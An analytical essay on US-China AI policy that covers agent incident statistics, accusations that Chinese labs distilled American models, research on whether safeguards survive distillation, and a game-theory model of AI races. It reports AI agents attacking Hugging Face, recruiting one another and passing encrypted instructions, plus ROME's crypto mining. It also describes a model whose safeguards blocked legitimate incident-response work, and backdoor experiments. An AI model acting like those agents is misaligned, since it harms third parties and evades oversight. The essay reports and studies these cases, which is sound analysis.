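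| | Agent runs | Incidents noticed | Share disclosed | Public reports | Incidents per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1,000,000 | 10 | 80% | 8 | 10 |
| Country B, equally safe | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10% | 1 | 10 |
| Country B, with fewer runs | 100,000 | 10 | 10% | 1 | 100 |
| Country B, with more incidents | 1,000,000 | 80 | 10% | 8 | 80 |

In the third row, country B has an eighth as many public reports as A, but its agents misbehave ten times as often. In the last row, the two countries have equal numbers of reports, but B's agents misbehave eight times as often. Someone who sees only the public reports can't tell which row is true.

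The real cases differ in how many agents were running and how well they were monitored. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for ExploitGym alone, while a smaller company that runs a few hundred has far fewer chances of a rare failure. Alibaba's firewall caught ROME's traffic, whereas OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. A company with no monitoring would have no incidents on record unless a victim complained.

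Companies also disclose incidents for different reasons. The ROME team voluntarily described its incident in a research paper. OpenAI came forward after Hugging Face had published its own account and gone to the police. Tencent commented on 16 October, two days after Swarmchasers published a report, and began tightening its network controls and monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026). News reports said this was apparently the first rogue-agent incident that a major Chinese company had acknowledged, although the Alibaba-linked team had described ROME's behaviour more than nine months earlier. Whether Tencent's was the first depends on whether a research paper counts as a company's admission.

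If few Chinese companies report incidents, they may have had few, failed to notice them or kept quiet about them. Tencent's case slightly favours the last two explanations, since outsiders found the incident. But one case can't show how common concealment is, and American companies may also have had incidents that nobody has reported.

Investigators also feel pressure not to disclose. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgments during editing, though they stand by their conclusions. If every admission is used to argue for restricting the company that made it, companies will have even less reason to be open, and this applies to Alibaba as much as to OpenAI.

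It is unclear what should count as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one or as 700, one for each agent that took part. Counting it once makes more sense for estimating how often incidents happen, because the agents recruited and instructed each other and so didn't act independently. But a measure of harm should give the attack far more weight than the search for zoo entrances.

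### What a fair comparison would need

To compare Chinese and American models fairly, a tester would have to give them the same tasks, tools, permissions and time in the same sandbox. Both groups would also need the same share of impossible tasks, because the trouble at OpenAI usually started with agents given such tasks. The tester would have to run both groups with their safeguards or both without them. The test should also include American open-weight models, or it would again confuse the effect of nationality with the effect of open weights.

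Rare behaviour takes many runs to measure. Suppose one model misbehaves in 1 run out of 1,000 and another in 2 out of 1,000. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of runs needed for each model is about

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) / (0.002 − 0.001)² ≈ 23,500.

The calculation assumes independent runs, so testers would have to prevent the agents from communicating. OpenAI's tests were roughly this size, so a leading company or a well-funded government laboratory could run such a test. Testers would still need several models from each country, because a difference between two models might come from their developers' training methods rather than their nationality.

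A laboratory can do this with downloaded Chinese weights, but it needs the developer's cooperation to do it with an unreleased research model, such as the one behind most of the activity at Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally, they would also test the effect of leaving out particular parts of the training data. In the ROME case, an investigator with that access could find out whether the agent had chosen to mine or had installed someone else's mining program.

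Comparing incidents outside the laboratory would require the United States and China to have similar rules about what companies must report, and some way to check that companies comply. Companies would also have to report the number of agent runs, so that others could calculate the rate of incidents. Until then, a ranking of countries by incidents would mostly reflect how open their companies are.

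### What the American incidents imply for policy on China

Supporters of tighter controls can cite the American incidents as well as the Chinese ones. They can argue that if a company with OpenAI's resources missed two months of warnings, a Chinese developer could lose control of its agents too, and the world might hear about it late or never because the developer's government is secretive. Denying that developer advanced chips would limit how many agents it could run and how capable they became. Some supporters add that a larger American lead would give American companies room to slow down.

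The point about secrecy is serious, because Wijk and colleagues could go into OpenAI and read its transcripts, and nobody has reported a comparable outside investigation at Alibaba or Tencent. But the argument supports using export controls to limit what Chinese developers can build. It is not a reason to stop Airbnb from running a finished copy of Qwen on American servers. It also assumes that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones, which the incident reports can't show.

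Opponents of restrictions have a more concrete example, from Hugging Face itself. When the company's security team began to analyse the attack by American AI agents, it turned to a leading American model, whose safeguards blocked the work. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the team then ran a Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, on its own machines. The team used it to decipher most of the agents' encrypted instructions, and because the model ran locally, Zhipu received none of the evidence.

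The Chinese model was useful in this case because of its weak safeguards, which CAISI counts against Chinese models. An American open-weight model of similar ability would have done the job just as well, and so might a closed American model with its filters relaxed for verified security teams. Until defenders have such alternatives, a ban on Chinese models would hurt them.

The Swarmchasers researchers concluded from the Tencent case that keeping agents within their limits is an unsolved problem for everyone, not just American laboratories. ByteDance announced a new unit for model and agent safety the same week, so at least one other large Chinese company seems to take the problem seriously.

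A ban on using Chinese models would also not protect against an agent that escapes from a Chinese company's own servers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, and an agent in Shenzhen could similarly attack a hospital in Ohio that had never used a Chinese model. The hospital would be better protected if Chinese and American developers had to monitor their agents' outgoing traffic and quickly warn anyone their agents had attacked, including victims abroad. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the attack on 20 July, a week after it ended, and even that warning depended on someone at OpenAI noticing the attack.

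## Allegations that Chinese developers copied American models

American officials and AI companies accuse six Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of Claude, GPT and other American models without permission. Many of the accusers also say the copies are dangerous because they have the originals' abilities without their safeguards. The evidence of copying is fairly detailed for some of the developers, although most of it comes from private logs. The evidence that copying makes a model more dangerous is much weaker.

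### How distillation works

Suppose a start-up wants its small model to repair faulty programs. It sends 10,000 faulty programs to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the teacher's corrections and explanations. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict those saved answers one token at a time. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

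L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the student gives to each token the teacher actually wrote. L is small when the student finds the teacher's answers unsurprising. With enough examples, the student also writes good corrections for programs it hasn't seen. The start-up never gets the teacher's weights or the filters that run on its developer's servers.

"Distillation" once had a narrower meaning. In the original method, from 2015, the student model learns the probabilities the teacher model gives to every possible next token. If the teacher is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" 90 percent and "Sydney" 8 percent, the student learns both figures, not just the word "Canberra". Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open American model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that API customers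 can't do this because the API doesn't give them the information they would need. The accusations against Chinese companies therefore concern training on the text the teacher produces.

Developers routinely train one model on another's outputs, often to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. Doing this with another company's model is a breach if that company's terms forbid it. American providers generally forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Lambert says that American academics and small developers used to worry about breaking such terms, but that no provider has taken action against the smaller developers.

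American companies also train models on the output of Chinese ones. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026). Chinese developers are accused of using the same training technique, but through accounts opened under false pretences, whereas Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5's weights.

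### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said it had seen accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" getting around its access restrictions, The News International reports. OpenAI described its evidence as "indicative of ongoing attempts" at distillation, in a passage quoted by Defense One (2026). The quoted passages don't give the number of accounts or exchanges, and evidence of attempts doesn't show how much of the data DeepSeek used. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

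Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek (about 1 percent of the total).

Anthropic said it had matched details attached to the requests with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. It caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still training the model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own platforms.

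These details make it unlikely that Anthropic mistook ordinary customers for competitors. But it published no logs or actual requests, only one prompt resembling those it saw. Anthropic said that one network of accounts also carried unrelated customers' requests, and outsiders can't check how well it separated these from the rest.

In a letter of 10 June to two senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign to extract Claude's capabilities, with 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The exchanges average about 26 per account per day. A programmer who uses Claude all day could easily exceed that, so the case against Alibaba depends on patterns across accounts that only Anthropic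 can see.

Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, which is one piece of evidence outsiders can observe for themselves. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert attributes this to training on Claude's text, because a model trained on another model's answers picks up phrases that recur in them. This supports the general accusation, but it doesn't show how much of Claude's text a developer used or how the developer got it.

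### What the US government has added

In April the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said that foreign entities, mostly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Its memo named no companies, but a State Department cable that month named Moonshot among others, according to Quartz (2026). *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander".

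The office's director, Michael Kratsios, made a more specific accusation on 22 July, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. The Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* reports that he wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, an Anthropic model, to build K3. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* reports that he did not explain how the government got this information, and that Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop before publication.

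The dates raise some doubt about this accusation. Anthropic disabled access to Fable worldwide after the Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June, less than five weeks before K3's launch. Given this timeline, Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Moonshot could still have used some of Fable's answers late in training, and it could have learned much more from older versions of Claude.

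On 27 July, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) that the American threats of sanctions "lack any actual evidence" and were a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short time between the American and Chinese releases. The timing is a reasonable objection to the claim about Fable but not to Anthropic's February figures, which the ministry did not address.

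On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and the Shanghai developer StepFun of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work and repeat the claim that Moonshot used Fable 5 to train K3.

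The agencies list the American models each company used and the skills it was after, such as software engineering or legal work, but don't publish the records behind these lists. One list can't be right as written. The agencies write that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of the 12, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had already released R1 that January. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3.

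Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away, so using its outputs is hard to call theft of a restricted capability. These mistakes and questionable inclusions suggest that the lists aren't a reliable record of which data went into which model, but they don't refute the main accusation, which is consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI reported separately.

The agencies say the Chinese government "likely" knew about the distillation, but they give no public evidence for this. Even if the government did know, that would not show that it ordered the distillation.

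### Whether a copied model loses its safeguards

Anthropic's February statement first says that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", then makes the weaker claim that they are "unlikely to retain" them. The weaker claim is plausible. If a developer asks Claude only for help with programming, the saved answers will contain few refusals, so a model trained on them would see few examples of refusing requests such as help building a bioweapon. The developer would have to add its own safety training, as would an American company distilling the same answers.

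Copying a teacher model's refusals may not be enough to make a student model safe either. For *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues sent about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three small open-weight models on its replies. They then tested these models on 3,150 other prompts, using an AI grader to judge which answers were unsafe.

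| Model | Developer's country | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | US | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | US | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | China | 5.7% | 8.3% |

The teacher gave unsafe answers to only 3.1 percent of the prompts. Repeated runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, but the change for Llama could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues partly blame o1-mini's more nuanced replies, which discuss a sensitive subject while declining to give the harmful part. They estimate that these made up a third of the replies. Removing them reduced the damage and left two of the students safer than before training. The students also got worse at school mathematics, so the training may have damaged them more generally.

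The experiment shows that safety doesn't pass automatically from teacher to student. It is less useful as a test of the accusation against Chinese developers, because they allegedly wanted coding and reasoning data rather than refusals. The student models had also already received safety training, which the new training could disturb. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) cites earlier findings that even harmless training data can weaken safeguards added late in training.

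*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) provides better support for Anthropic's view. The researchers gave teacher models a backdoor that made them refuse whenever a trigger appeared. Student models trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, although benchmark ability passed to students even through sequences of numbers. Ordinary safeguards also make a model refuse only in certain circumstances, so they might be similarly hard to copy by accident. The comparison is loose, though, because a hidden trigger is much rarer than an openly harmful request.

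Results for other traits are mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilling from a reasoning model left toxic output fairly close to its previous level, with rates on harmless prompts of 20.3 percent for the students and 17.7 percent for ordinary instruction-trained models. Stereotyped answers roughly doubled, from 4.9 to 10.5 percent, while protection of private information improved. A student can also pick up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to them, which *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) calls subliminal learning. In principle, a student could acquire a teacher's caution this way as well as its faults, but it is unclear whether this happens between models as different as Claude and Kimi.

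Developers can pass safeguards from one model to another if they try. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a small DeepSeek model's average score for harmful behaviour fell by 14.3 points after training on safety data from a Qwen model, though using safety data from a different model family made reasoning worse. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a teacher model that refused nearly all requests, including harmless ones. Its student model learned the safety behaviour without refusing harmless requests.

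The experiments differ greatly from the alleged copying. The largest student model that Zhang and colleagues tested had 14 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Anthropic counted more than 20 times as many exchanges with Claude from Moonshot as from DeepSeek, yet Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 resisted jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's models in *ForesightSafety Bench*. That comparison is rough, because DeepSeek may have relied more on OpenAI's models than on Claude.

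Anthropic could test its claim directly by training two copies of an open-weight model on the same coding problems, one with Claude's answers and one with programmers' answers, and then giving both the same safety training. If the copy trained on Claude's answers were easier to jailbreak, distillation would be the cause. If both resisted jailbreaks equally well, the problem would be developers who neglect safety training, whatever data they use.

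### How much of a model's ability copying can explain

Lambert guesses that an exchange of the kind Anthropic reported contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Applying this to Anthropic's figures gives a rough idea of how much text each company could have collected.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
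| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion |

For comparison, OpenThoughts 3, a public dataset for training reasoning, has about 10 billion tokens, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*. Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba could therefore have gathered enough data to improve their models noticeably. Lambert considers DeepSeek's share negligible, which may be a little too dismissive, since the high end of its estimated range is close to the 4 billion tokens that were enough to distil DeepSeek's own R1 into smaller models. But DeepSeek already knew how to build a reasoning model, and some of its requests were for other purposes.

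The 4-billion figure comes from *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI also examined how well distillation preserved R1's abilities. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a Qwen student model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. A large enough student can therefore learn a great deal about a narrow subject, but such results probably exaggerate the benefit, because distilled models often do worse outside the tests their developers had in mind.

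In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs severalfold, but not tenfold. If "severalfold" means three to five times, distillation would close about 48 to 70 percent of a tenfold gap on a logarithmic scale. That is a substantial saving, but the estimate does not measure how much of a model's ability came from another developer.

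Copying also can't replace the whole training process. The student model still needs pretraining on an enormous amount of text, and in reinforcement learning it has to learn from its own attempts, for which another model's answers are no substitute. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. He also says that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that outputs from a good teacher sometimes make a student worse. The blog Interconnected argues that losing access to American models would only temporarily set back the Chinese laboratories that rely on them, and that independent companies would suffer most.

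Lambert's own work depends on synthetic data, so he has reasons to defend the technique. But he and Epoch AI explain their reasoning, while the three agencies base their claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development mostly on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. On the public evidence, copying probably saves these companies months of work and a good deal of money, but it doesn't appear to account for most of what their models can do.

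### Two readings of what copying means for chip controls

Anthropic argues that distillation shows why export controls on chips are needed. It says much of China's fast progress came from American models, and that people are wrong to take this progress as proof that the controls have failed. It adds that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Uren also thinks the controls are working, and cites reports that a shortage of computing power held back DeepSeek V4.

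The Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues in *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) that Chinese companies use distillation to get around the export controls. When Claude writes an answer for MiniMax, the computation runs on American chips, so MiniMax in effect uses computing power it can't buy. Lambert likewise calls distillation a shortcut to more compute.

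Both readings can be partly true. A shortage of chips gives companies a reason to copy, and copying reduces the shortage's effect. But supporters of the controls can't treat slow Chinese progress as proof that the policy works and fast progress as proof that companies cheated, because then no result would count against the policy. A better test would be whether Chinese developers fall further behind if American companies block most distillation. If they did, copying had been weakening the controls. If they kept pace, either the controls matter less than supporters think or the companies are getting chips some other way. Kratsios has accused Moonshot of using restricted chips as well as distillation, so K3 alone isn't enough evidence to settle the question.

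### Where officials combine property and safety

Theft would not in itself make K3 more dangerous. If Moonshot had bought a licence from Anthropic and trained K3 on the same data, Anthropic would have no complaint about theft, but the model would be the same and equally useful to a hacker. It would also be as useful to a hacker if Moonshot had reached the same ability without copying anything.

Copying matters for safety in one respect: it could bring dangerous abilities to open-weight models sooner. UK AISI found that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on hacking. If distillation shortened that gap by even two months, slowing distillation would be useful. But this would also apply to American open-weight models. If distillation removed safeguards, the House committees' plan to let American developers train on leading American models would have the same problem.

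American officials often combine safety and commercial complaints about distillation. In the April memo, Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). "Strip" is misleading, because a company that trains on Claude's answers never receives Claude's safeguards. Kratsios also complained of commercial harm in the memo, saying that foreign companies could undercut the American market with products that do comparably well on selected benchmarks, according to ASIS International.

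The September advisory is a cybersecurity document, yet its summary describes the danger as a threat to "U.S. technological leadership" and doesn't claim that the copied models are unsafe. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, warned that distillation could "close the gap in advancements made by American companies", according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. The House committees' inquiry covers both the alleged theft and the use of Chinese models in American products, according to CyberScoop.

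Some proposed remedies do fit the complaint about intellectual property, including the sanctions that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised in July. He also threatened Entity List designations, writing that "open source is not open season on American IP", according to PC Watch. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of companies responsible for such copying and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Existing export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation, according to Osmonbekov (2026), so a new law may be necessary if Congress wants to punish it. Critics reply that OpenAI and Anthropic trained their own models on other people's work without consent. That is a fair reason to ask for consistent rules, but it doesn't excuse opening thousands of fraudulent accounts.

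The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, which could create a safety problem. Safety researchers and outside evaluators should be told about such changes, according to Help Net Security, but ordinary customers might not be. If Anthropic mistook a hospital's programmers for a Chinese laboratory, the hospital could get worse code without knowing why.

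## The argument that safety requires keeping China behind

Anthropic's complaint about copying ends in a call for tighter chip controls, and the company also has a broader argument for them. On this view, nobody can build advanced AI safely unless Chinese developers stay well behind American ones. The argument is about what Chinese companies can build, so it would hold even if no American ever used a Chinese model. It runs as follows:

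1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, through deliberate misuse or because people lose control of it.
2. A developer with a comfortable lead can afford to be careful, while one with a close rival can't.
3. Export controls on chips preserve the American lead over China.
4. Chinese developers would be less careful than American ones if they caught up.
5. For the sake of safety, therefore, the United States should restrict China's access to chips.

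### How a case about power became a case about safety

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of this argument, but he first made a different one, mostly about military power, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips. He argued that if China could get that many, it might put more talent and money into military uses than the United States and take a commanding lead. If it couldn't, America and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI systems can help build better AI systems. He described DeepSeek's staff as smart, curious researchers who were "beholden to an authoritarian government", and did not accuse the company of carelessness.

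In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China also recommended wider chip controls and stricter enforcement, but for different reasons. In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the committee accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, slanting answers to suit the Communist Party, copying American models, and running on tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, some of them restricted.

Only the accusation about restricted chips leads directly to that recommendation, and it supports better enforcement more than wider rules. A chip ban wouldn't stop DeepSeek's app from collecting data or make its answers about Taiwan more honest. The committee could have argued that a company that behaves badly shouldn't have powerful hardware, but that would justify punishing DeepSeek, whereas the controls apply to every Chinese developer.

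Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) added the safety premises. It argued that if Chinese laboratories were level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also argued that tighter controls and action against distillation might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

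In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could keep up. Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, because otherwise projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) quotes him as writing that those projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Amodei also wanted the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

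The two essays propose incompatible uses for the lead. In 2025 the argument was that the lead mattered because AI could build better AI and make the advantage permanent. By November 2026 Amodei was calling it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let a model build its successor with no human involvement, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). American companies can use a year's lead for testing or for getting further ahead, but they can't use the same year for both. Anyone who supports the controls on safety grounds needs to say how much of the lead American companies would give up, and what would make them do it.

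### Whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe

Amodei's main example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his judgement, but a reader can accept the premise without accepting his dates. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) puts the median forecast for human extinction from AI at around 5 percent, with higher figures for outcomes such as a permanent loss of control. Even a much lower probability would justify a good deal of caution.

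But the premise also applies to American AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were American, and Amodei says that similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic. This is hard to reconcile with his description of American companies as "carefully preventing" the risks.

Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, notices that Amodei fears nobody will control autonomous agents, but when he writes about a Chinese lead, he imagines AI obeying the Chinese state. Amodei does mention both dangers in the China passage, but they call for different responses. An American lead helps if the main danger is that a Chinese government will use AI to dominate others, but if the main danger is that any developer may lose control, it helps only to the extent that American developers use it to be careful.

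### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a short game theory paper. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much effort to put into safety, but that effort slows the team down.

| Symbol | Meaning |
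|---|---|
| c | A team's capability |
| s | The safety level a team chooses, from 0 to 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster |
| c − s | The team's speed; the highest value wins the race |
| Δ | The leader's capability minus the rival's |
| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster) |

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0.

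Suppose that there are two teams, that they know each other's capabilities, and that the leader chooses safety level s. The rival can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it on average. Or it can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and overtake, which is worth almost s − Δ. It has no reason to overtake as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e. If it were any more careful, the rival would skip safety precautions and win.

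If a leader has a capability of 0.7, a rival has 0.5, and their enmity is 0.5, then the lead is 0.2 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.4. The rival would prefer to win this way, because a 40 percent chance of a safe victory is worth 0.4 to it, while the leader's victory would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

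| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |

In this model, doubling the lead cuts the risk from 60 to 20 percent, as supporters of chip controls would expect, but halving the enmity cuts it by the same amount. A policy that doubles both the lead and the enmity leaves the risk at 60 percent. Chip controls therefore make the modeled race safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to say whether they do.

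Armstrong and his co-authors also found that extra teams can add to the danger, and that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that can see a close rival knows exactly how much safety it must give up. This is an argument against public rankings of the two countries' AI models, but not against inspections. The teams in the paper's model can't make agreements, whereas a real agreement to slow down would need a way to check that both sides were keeping to it.

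The model leaves out a great deal. It has only one race, with one winner. Safety always slows a team down, whereas a real company may find that a more reliable AI system also sells better. A disaster can never be worse for a team than victory by its most hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, removes some of these limits. In its model, two countries can each race or pause, and the harm from losing control of AI can exceed the benefit of winning.

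Whether the two countries race or pause depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, how harmful losing control would be, and uncertainty about the technology. Sometimes both race or both pause. In the situation called Trust, each country would rather both paused but fears being the only one to stop. In Subversion, the leader would pause, but the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to catch up.

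The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that Amodei's essay assumes Subversion and proposes the wrong remedy for it. In the model, the laggard stops when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, rather than when it has fewer chips. Yet Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. That is a good criticism of the essay's balance, but real chip controls could still give Chinese officials time to change their minds.

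### Whether American companies would use a lead to be careful

Each leading American developer's closest rival is another American developer, not a Chinese one. Freedom Bunker reports that, according to Amodei, leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In the race model, the nearest competitor can matter most. If the example also includes a second American company that is 0.05 behind the leader and has an enmity of only 0.25, the leader can choose a safety level of no more than 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, and the risk rises to 80 percent. Doubling the lead over the Chinese team from 0.2 to 0.4 would then leave the risk unchanged.

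Anthropic has voluntarily given up some of its lead. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. It also bars new frontier models from working on their successors for 14 days, except on safety research. Six weeks is about 12 to 23 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead. But Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. This is roughly what the theoretical model would predict, and it is why Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on every American developer. Such a law would do more to make American companies careful than a bigger lead over China would.

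A company may also be able to set a good example without leading. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei admits that a company can do this from second place.

Amodei treats the American lead as a fixed number of months by which the United States could slow down without falling behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the lead isn't fixed, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. It compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. Chinese developers can distil American models, reuse efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, train on the same kinds of tasks, and read what American researchers publish. ChinaTalk estimates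 that China is 6 to 7 months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't do any of this.

If Chinese companies learn from American models, slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones. When American companies hold back new models for six months, Chinese companies have six months' less material to learn from. ChinaTalk expects such delays to preserve the real gap in ability and perhaps widen it. Limits on computing power or on using AI to automate research would reduce the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also argues that slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones.

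These are estimates, and a country that couldn't copy might invest more in its own research. Some critics of Amodei think he has already conceded too much. Leavy's *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) agrees with President Trump, who rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". But if ChinaTalk is roughly right, the United States could require more testing at home without waiting for China.

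### How far chip controls slow Chinese developers

The United States began restricting sales of its best AI chips to China in 2022. Nvidia could still legally sell China the H800, a chip designed to comply with those limits, until the United States closed this large gap in the rules in October 2023. Amodei argued in 2025 that DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips didn't show that the controls had failed. He said that the controls were meant to deny China millions of chips, that some of DeepSeek's had been legal when shipped, and that smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips much more easily than a hundred billion dollars' worth.

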